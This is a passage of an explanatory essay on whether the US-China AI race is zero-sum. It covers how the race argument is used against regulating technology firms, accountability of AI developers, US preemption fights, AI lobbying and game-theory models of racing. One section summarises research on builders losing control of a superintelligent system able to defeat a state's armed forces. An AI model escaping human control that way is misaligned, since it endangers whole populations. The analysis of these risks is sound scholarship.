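# Zero-sum thinking about AI competition and the accountability of large technology firms

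## What do zero-sum competition and accountability mean here?

Countries compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, and so do the companies that build AI systems. Politicians and executives often describe this competition as a race that one country will win and the other will lose. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is US President Donald Trump's version, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote as an example of the race narrative. From the picture of a race, many people draw a conclusion about law:

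1. AI competition between countries is zero-sum, so whatever one country gains, the other loses.
2. A country that constrains its own technology firms therefore helps its rival.
3. So it should not constrain them.

The competitiveness argument claims that constraining a country's own technology firms gives an advantage to a rival power. This does not follow from the zero-sum premise alone. Two football clubs competing for one league title are in a zero-sum contest, yet a club that makes its players pass a heart exam isn't helping the other club. A rule can also help a competitor when the competition isn't zero-sum. Two bakeries in a growing town can both prosper, but a costly hygiene rule that binds only one of them will still send some of its customers to the other. So a person can believe that AI competition is zero-sum without believing that regulation puts the country at a disadvantage,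 and vice versa.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies three more assumptions that the inference needs. They underlie what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The first is that a lead gained by moving faster will last. The second is that oversight slows developers down enough to matter. The third is that the extra speed does more for national security than the oversight would have done. Abiri, a law professor, rejects all three, but people who accept the inference can also use the list to see what they have to show.

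### Zero-sum, positive-sum and relative gains

In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to the same total whatever happens. Say countries A and B compete for a fixed set of contracts worth 100. If A wins 60, B gets 40, and if A raises its share to 70, B's falls to 30. Because the total is fixed, they can't both gain by cooperating.

Suppose that A owns a batch of computer chips worth 20 to A and 50 to B. If A sells them to B for 30, A gains 10 and B gains 20. If they don't trade, neither gains anything. The sale is a positive-sum outcome, meaning that it leaves the players better off in total than another available outcome, in this case by 30. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because the total is fixed. For the same reason, no outcome of a zero-sum game can be worse for both players than another. If an AI accident could leave both countries worse off, then the game between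 them is not strictly zero-sum, however bitter the rivalry.

Many people who call AI competition zero-sum know that trade can benefit both sides. They are worried about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival. In the chip sale at a price of 30, A gains 10 and B gains 20, so A's relative gain is −10 and B's is +10. Relative gains always add up to zero, because anything that moves A ahead of B moves B behind A by the same amount. So if both countries cared only about the gap, the sale would be a zero-sum game, even though it creates 30 in value. A would refuse any price below 35 because B would pull ahead, and B would refuse any price above 35 because A would.

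Real states presumably care about both their own gains and their rivals'. Suppose each country scores a deal as its own gain minus half of the rival's gain. Then A will accept any price above 30 and B will accept any price below 40, so they can trade anywhere in between. If neither cared about the other's gains, any price between 20 and 50 would do. The more weight the two countries put on the rival's gain, the narrower the range of prices that both will accept, until only 35 is left. The weight can also depend on the goods. A government might count a rival's gains heavily for missile guidance and hardly at all for cancer drugs.

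Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much weight states give to relative gains. Powell describes the two sides in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. Neoliberal institutionalists, who assume that states look mainly at their own ("absolute") gains, emphasize the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists, who assume that states worry largely about relative gains, emphasize the prospects for conflict.

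A real chip sale shows the difference. On December 9, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia, the American chip designer, export its H200 processors to China, with a 25% fee on all sales. Babic and Wong (2026) recount that many in the American establishment, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused Trump of "selling out" national security. A critic can make that objection without believing that the United States loses money on the sale, as long as they think China's gain from the chips matters more than the revenue.

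### The race of states and the race of companies

The phrase "AI race" conflates two contests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a "barely controlled" race between two superpowers from another among roughly five companies, or "perhaps just two", or at most a dozen.

The superpowers are the United States and China. The United States led for years, but *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Associated Press, 2026) described China as rapidly catching up. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world shortly after its release. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, also counts "middle powers" among the players, meaning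 countries trying to stay out of either superpower's shadow. The European Union has a lot of AI law but, by Ferguson's count, really only one AI company, Mistral of France.

The other contest is between firms. Those that train the most capable AI models are called frontier developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of competitive developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026. Gul argues that these firms compete with one another as hard as they compete with foreign rivals. Some of the firms, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, belong to Big Tech, the few very large companies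 that own the main digital platforms, cloud services and AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic are younger companies that started with AI models.

It is useful to distinguish the race between companies from the race between states because a change in one can leave the other unaffected. When a customer drops OpenAI for Anthropic, the companies' positions change but that of the United States does not. A safety rule that binds every American developer equally might leave their ranking unchanged, while any disadvantage from the rule falls on the American side as a whole. The competitiveness argument is about the race between states, but the firms that would have to follow the rule are competing with each other and have their own reasons to dislike it.

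People also disagree about which race is real. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds a sense of zero-sum competition in Washington, in Beijing and in boardrooms around the world, though nobody in those places has a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), however, the US-China race began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and in important respects still is one. On that view, the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) is between mostly American companies.

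*What Does It Really Mean to Talk about Tech Competition?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that "tech competition" sometimes means rivalry among firms, which governments protect by restraining the dominant ones, and sometimes means rivalry among nations, which leads governments to promote those same firms. One government office can therefore treat a company as a monopolist while another treats it as a national champion, a company that a government shields or supports because officials think it serves the country's standing against rivals.

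### Accountability

Nobody is against accountability, as the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens remarked in 2007, and the word has come to mean almost anything good. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

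In 2026, for example, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* described a case that accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and of failing to safeguard people who ask for health advice. The actor is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, because a program can't pay damages or lose a license. The forum is the court. OpenAI has to respond to the suit, which concerns what the company tested, what it knew about bad medical answers, and which safeguards it put in place. The other side's lawyers and the judge can question its response. The court can then decide whether OpenAI is liable, and if it is, the company may have to pay damages.

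If OpenAI published a long report on how ChatGPT handles medical questions, that would be transparency. Bovens treats transparency as useful for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to scrutinize the report. If OpenAI hired an outside auditor, the duty to explain would be self-imposed. Bovens allows for that, but the auditor's findings must be able to have consequences for OpenAI. The consequences only have to be possible, so the court would still have held OpenAI to account if the company won the Florida case outright.

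Bovens was writing about public authorities in the European Union, but I think his definition carries over fairly well to companies, because the forum doesn't have to be the actor's boss. A court, for example, can hold a minister to account without being the minister's boss. Finding the forum is harder for a company. A minister answers to the parliament that delegated the power, but nobody delegated power to a chatbot company with users all over the world.

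In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also separates two uses of the word. Accountability as a virtue is a good quality of an organization, while accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The competitiveness argument concerns the mechanism, since that is the part that can burden a firm. The mechanism mostly works after a firm has acted, although a firm that expects questions later may behave differently now. A developer that can release whatever it likes but must answer for the harm bears a different kind of burden from one that needs permission first, and the word "constrain" covers both.

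### What firms might have to answer for

Four kinds of consequence are at issue, and they affect different people. The first is harm to users. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medication before her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

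Market power hurts competitors and customers. The CSIS essay gives the example of Google, whose dominance in search and advertising technology drew action from the US antitrust agencies.

Security failures are odder because the developer is also a victim. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, mention at least one known breach in which intruders stole proprietary data from a major AI company's systems. If the intruders work for a rival state, the private firm's poor security becomes a loss for its country in the race between states.

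For military use, Arbel and Tokson point to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The people these drones endanger have not agreed to any terms of service and may have no court to go to.

### Chips, open weights and antitrust

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. The computing power for this, called "compute", comes from specialized chips in data centers. Rendall and colleagues describe how more data and compute have steadily produced better performance for at least a decade. That makes the physical inputs scarce and strategic. Ferguson's list of bottlenecks includes chip factories, the advanced lithography machines that print the chips, electricity, and up to $9 trillion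 of capital spending over five years.

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. US-led controls have blocked China from buying some of the most advanced chips and machines. They haven't stopped all Chinese AI development. Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Moonshot announced that it would release Kimi K3 this way. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) explained that companies and governments would be able to customize the model and run it on their own systems. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access. This matters for accountability because a developer can change or withdraw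 a private model after something goes wrong, but can't recall copies of weights it has published.

Antitrust law protects competition among firms. In the United States, its core is the Sherman Act, which prohibits both monopolization and agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The act is short, so its application depends heavily on past court rulings. The ban on monopolization threatens a national champion, while the ban on agreements could be a problem for AI developers that agree to hold back a dangerous model, because they are competitors agreeing to withhold a product.

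## How did rivalry with China become an argument against regulating technology firms?

Technology companies were using the competitiveness argument before ChatGPT, at first mostly against antitrust law. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data, and an Associated Press photographer photographed his notes. They included an answer in case a senator suggested breaking up the company: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." A year later Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, told CNBC that people were also worried about the power of Chinese companies, and that "these companies are not going to be broken up."

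Wheeler (2020), in *Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home*, collected both remarks and others from the same period. A Facebook executive warned that China would end up "rewiring" the financial system if the company's planned digital currency, Libra, failed. T-Mobile and Sprint pitched their merger as a way to keep up with China in 5G. Wheeler isn't a neutral observer, because he rejected a similar merger in 2014 as chairman of the US communications regulator.

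In mid-2019 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said he would be "very careful about directly affecting the structure of the industry", but his reason was that the platforms are free and useful to consumers. China is much more prominent in the work of two bodies he chaired, a national commission on AI and security that Congress set up and its privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project has called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore."

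The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has documented how the argument spread to other kinds of law. In September 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security risks of several competition bills. The group pointed out that one of the bills would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill because the country was "in a global race with China" over AI.

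By 2025, technology firms and the US government were both using the argument against regulation of AI itself. Abiri has collected many of their statements. At an AI summit in Paris in February, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and also warned of authoritarian regimes that use AI to strengthen their militaries. In March, companies sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome."

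Both companies then asked for relief from state laws. OpenAI complained about a "patchwork" of proposed rules and suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy."

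Zuckerberg's 2018 notes defended Facebook's size, on the theory that a smaller company would be a weaker competitor, while the 2025 documents mostly defend speed. Someone could accept that breaking up Google would weaken the United States and still think Google has time to test its models before releasing them.

Chinese officials seem to reason in a similar way. When Beijing drafted rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a blanket requirement for advance licenses from the final version but kept strict content rules and security assessments. Abiri suspects that fear of falling behind played a part, but infers this from public statements and successive drafts because the deliberations are secret. If Abiri is right, lobbyists in each country can cite the other government's leniency as an argument against regulation.

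### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed little AI legislation, so the fight over regulation has largely been about state laws. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the clause, the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

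By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the final bill left it out. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, because a president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to do so.

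The administration has continued to press the states, with mixed results. In July 2026 it published a proposal against state AI laws that it considers ideological. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

In August the Justice Department sided with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Minnesota (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota had banned AI tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It is hard to see how such a ban would help a Chinese developer catch up, and xAI bases its complaint on freedom of speech instead. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused on September 4 to suspend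 the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

In Congress, preemption of state AI laws is now being offered in exchange for federal safety requirements. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in the House. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within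 hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate majority leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what Reuters learned about the terms in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

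When Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Sixteen months later he was negotiating a bill that might let the federal government stop a product launch.

Neither bill has become law. In late September, News From The States judged that Congress was unlikely to act before the midterm elections (*'Dumbfounds us all'*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption than Obernolte and Trahan want.

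Trump could still veto it. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the veto threat as a chance to get lighter rules. As of early December 2026, there is no general federal preemption of state AI laws, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court stops them.

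### What the argument has to assume

The argument rests on the three premises that Abiri identifies:

1. **A lasting lead.** A burst of speed produces a technological gap that rivals can't quickly close. People who believe this point to the cost of data centers, to export controls on chips, and to the trouble customers have in switching away from AI that is built into their software.
2. **Costly rules.** Licensing, testing and disclosure slow developers down enough to matter.
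3. **A net gain in security.** Arriving first brings more security than haste destroys.

The second premise covers both one-time delays and permanent slowdowns. Suppose a testing rule delays every American model by two months. If the American lead is eight months, as CAISI estimated, it would shrink to six and stay there. If a rule instead made American developers permanently 10% slower while Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink a little every month and disappear after 80 months. Someone who argues that regulation will make the United States lose the race needs to show that it would cause a permanent slowdown, or explain why a two-month delay would be decisive.

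They might have such a reason. Abiri thinks that AI leads last for months, not years, but concedes that giving up oversight could be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. So the first premise is not strictly necessary, because a short lead is enough if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't undo. In that case, the argument depends almost entirely on the third premise.

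None of the three premises is about a zero-sum game, so a critic can refute the zero-sum claim without refuting the claim that rules are burdensome, or the reverse. Abiri accepts the race for the sake of argument and disputes the rest. Even if Abiri is right that good rules burden developers little, the United States and China could still be in a zero-sum contest over, say, military superiority.

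Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that it was imminent, they write, and Beijing was focused on spreading AI through the economy, with no sign of a Manhattan Project. Chinese models have come much closer to the frontier since then, although a strong model from a private company doesn't show what the government is aiming for. Even if they are still right, a badly written testing law in California could delay American developers by months, and some of their customers might move to a Chinese open-weight model.

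Concern about foreign rivals and support for light regulation are also separable in practice. In a 2021 order on competition, President Joe Biden accepted that foreign monopolies were a growing threat but concluded that the United States needed more competition at home, not tolerance for its own monopolies. Londono wants light rules to protect innovation, a reason that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

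### Who benefits

Wheeler calls the China argument a "smokescreen" that lets dominant companies write their own rules. In his view, the companies like to talk about break-ups because break-ups are slow and rare. The AT&T break-up took nearly ten years from the first filing. While politicians argue about the size of companies, they pay less attention to conduct, such as how a few companies keep the data that smaller competitors would need.

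AI Now adds that the argument helps companies get public money as well as avoid rules. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, American developers have cited the race when asking for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and the scrapping of state regulation. OpenAI has warned that "America loses" if such requests are refused.

The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the committees backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. An opposing network, Public First,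 favors regulation.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main figures from that analysis:

| Spending in the 2026 midterms | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of that spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, general election, up to October 26 | $7.4 million |
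| Leading the Future, cash still on hand | $34 million |

Bores had written an AI regulation bill as a member of the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress in a Manhattan district. He lost the Democratic primary in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog says this routing breaks the disclosure rules.

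The money achieved little in the general election. According to Hashim, Leading the Future entered only one competitive race, in South Carolina, and lost it. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported also lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

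That reads too much into it, because a Republican in a close race was likely to lose that year regardless of who paid for the advertisements. The Democrats won at least seven Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas that they had not held since the 1930s (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim, who welcomes the result, doesn't think AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The effect on Congress may be larger, because members who watched Leading the Future lose have less reason to fear it.

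A person who profits from an argument can still be right, but the profit matters more when outsiders can't check the claim. If a car company says a safety rule will add $1,000 to the cost of each car, outsiders can't see its books and have reason to doubt the number, but if it says the rule exempts imported cars, anyone can read the rule and check. The lobbyists' point in 2021 about foreign mergers could also be checked. A developer's claim that testing would set it back by six months is more like the car company's cost estimate, and it needs evidence from someone else.

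Many people who see AI as a race with China have no obvious commercial stake in saying so. Abiri, who is unsympathetic to the argument, accepts that national security concerns, and not only commercial interests, are central to it. Both Democrats and Republicans see AI as a race. Senator Maria Cantwell has said that "we want to win against China", and Biden insisted in his farewell address that America must lead the development of AI. He also warned in that speech about what AI could do without safeguards, so he evidently didn't think the race ruled them out.

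Officials are not always independent of the technology industry, though. In 2021, twelve former senior defense officials signed a letter that resembled the lobby group's paper against the competition bills. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to Big Tech.

### The developers change their position

In 2026 the leading developers started to ask for some of the rules that they had been warning about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published within five weeks of one another. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before the public can use them, but they disagree about who should be in charge:

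- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum, modeled on the nuclear watchdog IAEA, which would certify companies and countries.

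The Trump administration has moved in the same direction, with less enthusiasm. In public it continued to oppose regulating AI in anything like the way drugs are regulated, for fear of slowing American companies in the race with China. But it was also worried about cyberattacks, and over the summer it twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Officials admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach would not work.

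The developers still want some of what they asked for in 2025, including federal preemption of state laws. All three chief executives want the United States to set the terms, and none of them wants the states to do it. Their companies also stand to gain from the new proposals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while a startup or an open-source developer may not. Critics call this danger regulatory capture, meaning that rules written for safety end up protecting the largest companies. Anyone who doubted the developers in 2025 because they would profit from having no rules has the same reason to scrutinize their current proposals.

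## Which kind of game is the AI race?

A government that worries about a rival's AI might score its own position by taking its own capability and subtracting some share of the rival's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use this formula for two competing economies. If m1 and m2 are the capabilities of countries 1 and 2, then

U1 = m1 − k × m2 and U2 = m2 − k × m1

where k is the weight that each country puts on the other's capability. (The original writes the weight as ψ.) In the chip sale described earlier, each country subtracted half of its rival's gain, so k was 0.5.

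The two scores add up to (1 − k) × (m1 + m2). If k is 1, the total is zero whatever the capabilities are, so the game is strictly zero-sum. For any other k, the total changes with the countries' combined capability.

| Capabilities | Scores at k = 1 | Scores at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 2 and −2 | 6 and 3 |
| 15 and 13 | 2 and −2 | 8.5 and 5.5 |

If both countries gain five points of capability, neither is better or worse off at k = 1, because only the gap between them counts. At k = 0.5, both are better off by 2.5, even though the gap is the same.

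A weight above 1 doesn't make the game zero-sum either. At k = 1.5, the same increase lowers each country's score by 2.5 points, so two extremely hostile governments would both benefit from a deal to hold their capabilities down. Each would also want to break the deal, since a country always raises its score by improving its own AI.

If k = 1 again, but hurried development creates a risk of an accident with an expected loss of 4 points for each country, the scores of 2 and −2 become −2 and −6. The total falls from 0 to −8, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and both countries would gain by removing the risk. This assumes that each government cares about its own losses. A government that cared only about the gap between the scores would be indifferent to an accident that hurt both countries equally. Few governments would be indifferent if the accident could kill their own population.

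### Four games

Once the zero-sum description fails, there are still many games left, and some of them end in a race. To tell them apart, suppose that two countries each choose between developing AI cautiously and rushing, without knowing what the other will choose. What matters is how each country ranks the four possible outcomes. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, uses such rankings to define the games that political scientists apply to rival states:

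| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Rush alone | Both cautious | Both rush | Cautious alone |
| Stag hunt | Both cautious | Rush alone | Both rush | Cautious alone |
| Chicken | Rush alone | Both cautious | Cautious alone | Both rush |
| Deadlock | Rush alone | Both rush | Both cautious | Cautious alone |

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, and end up with longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Chicken is two drivers heading straight at each other. In a deadlock, the players simply don't want to cooperate. Oye's example is two superpowers that both prefer an arms race to arms control. (Oye uses the word even if only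 one player feels this way. The table gives the symmetric version.)

The next table uses made-up numbers to show how one game turns into another. The first number in each cell is country 1's payoff. Every time a country rushes, each country's expected payoff falls by c, which is the extra probability of a disaster times the damage it would do to each country.

| | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 rushes |
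|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 3, 3 | −1 − c, 5 − c |
| **Country 1 rushes** | 5 − c, −1 − c | 2 − 2c, 2 − 2c |

If country 2 is cautious, country 1 gets 3 from caution and 5 − c from rushing, so it should rush if c is below 2. If country 2 rushes, country 1 gets −1 − c from caution and 2 − 2c from rushing, so it should rush if c is below 3. There are therefore three cases:

- **c below 2.** Rushing is better whatever the other country does, but both would prefer mutual caution. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
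- **c between 2 and 3.** The best reply is to copy the other country. This is a stag hunt, and both mutual caution and mutual rushing are stable, in the sense that neither country can do better by changing course alone.
- **c above 3.** Caution is better whatever the other country does. Some writers call this harmony.

Chicken never appears in this table, because in Chicken the second rusher must add much more danger than the first. Suppose that one rusher creates an expected loss of 1 for each country, but two create an expected loss of 5 for each, perhaps because a close race could lead to war. A country then gets 4 if it rushes alone, 3 if neither rushes, −2 if only the other rushes and −3 if both rush, so each wants to rush only if the other won't.

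Deadlock requires a race to be worth more to both countries. If the 2 in the bottom right cell were a 4, they would prefer mutual rushing to mutual caution as long as c was below 0.5.

### A race without a zero-sum game

If c is 1, mutual caution gives each country 3, a lone rusher gets 4 while the other country gets −2, and mutual rushing gives each 0. The totals are 6, 2 and 0, so the game is far from zero-sum. But whatever the other does, each country still does better by rushing, so both rush and get 0 when they could have had 3 each.

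A critic can prove that AI competition isn't zero-sum without proving that a country can safely slow down. If both countries are rushing and one becomes cautious on its own, it loses 2 and its rival gains 4, which is the outcome that people who make the competitiveness argument warn about.

This is only an argument against slowing down alone, though. An agreement that binds both countries would be worth 3 to each. The argument also applies only to rules that would move a country from rushing to caution, and a court ruling that makes OpenAI pay for bad medical advice probably wouldn't do that.

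Catalini and colleagues think the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that pauses to work on safety falls behind in capability if its rival keeps going, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result depends partly on leaving disaster out of the formula. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a prospective one. Governments may think this way, but the prisoner's dilemma then comes from an assumption about what they ignore. If a government started to count the disaster, the same reasoning could lead to a different game.

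### The case for a stag hunt

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) base their case on two properties of goods. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a sandwich, and excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. They see a two-party race as a contest for something rivalrous but not excludable. AI models are closer to the opposite. OpenAI keeps Chinese users out, so its models are excludable. But anyone can run a copy of DeepSeek's models without leaving less for others, so models are hardly rivalrous.

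Babic and Wong think a contest over goods of this kind is a stag hunt. The "stag" is partly the profit both countries can make by developing AI for the public, and partly the prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. Their example of a real race is the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses.

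However, the properties of a good don't determine how players rank the outcomes. A map of the enemy's minefields is excludable, and copying it takes nothing away from the original, but an army that has one would much rather keep it to itself. A government may feel the same about a model that finds flaws in its rival's software. The race is a stag hunt only if players prefer mutual caution to rushing alone, which Babic and Wong mostly assume. This assumption seems plausible for trade and accident prevention, but less so for weapons.

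Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrive at the same game from nearly the opposite starting point. They grant what advocates of racing usually believe, that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption implies three risks. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its deterrent, and might attack the data centers before it was finished. If the builders lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it could defeat theirs too. If they kept control, a handful of people would hold power over their own country that courts and legislatures might be unable to check.

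If all of this is right, even the winner of the race does badly, and both states would prefer that nobody built the AI they are racing for. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those payoffs, a state in this position gains 8 from restraint if its rival also holds back and loses 1 if the rival doesn't, so restraint has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival is holding back exceeds one in nine. The state therefore doesn't need to be certain of its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

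Other stag hunts are more demanding. In the matrix above, the chance has to exceed 3 − c, which is 10% at c = 2.9 but 90% at c = 2.1. Katzke and Futerman say that the required confidence falls as the gap between the two stable outcomes, mutual caution and mutual rushing, widens. But the gap alone isn't a good guide, since it is wide at both values of c (6.8 and 5.2). The required confidence depends on how much a state gains by matching its rival's caution compared with what it loses by being cautious alone.

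They also concede that a state might rationally build superintelligence. Suppose the United States is close to building it and puts the risk of losing control at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and considers that as bad as losing control. The United States will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if inspections could bring the 20% below 10%.

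Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its civilian and military uses look alike. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centers that satellites can see. They admit that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor agreements, but it might arrive too late to help with an agreement about whether to build it.

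### Does the second racer add danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a RAND Corporation model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose to accelerate or be cautious, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). The winner gets a payoff of A and the other country gets B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

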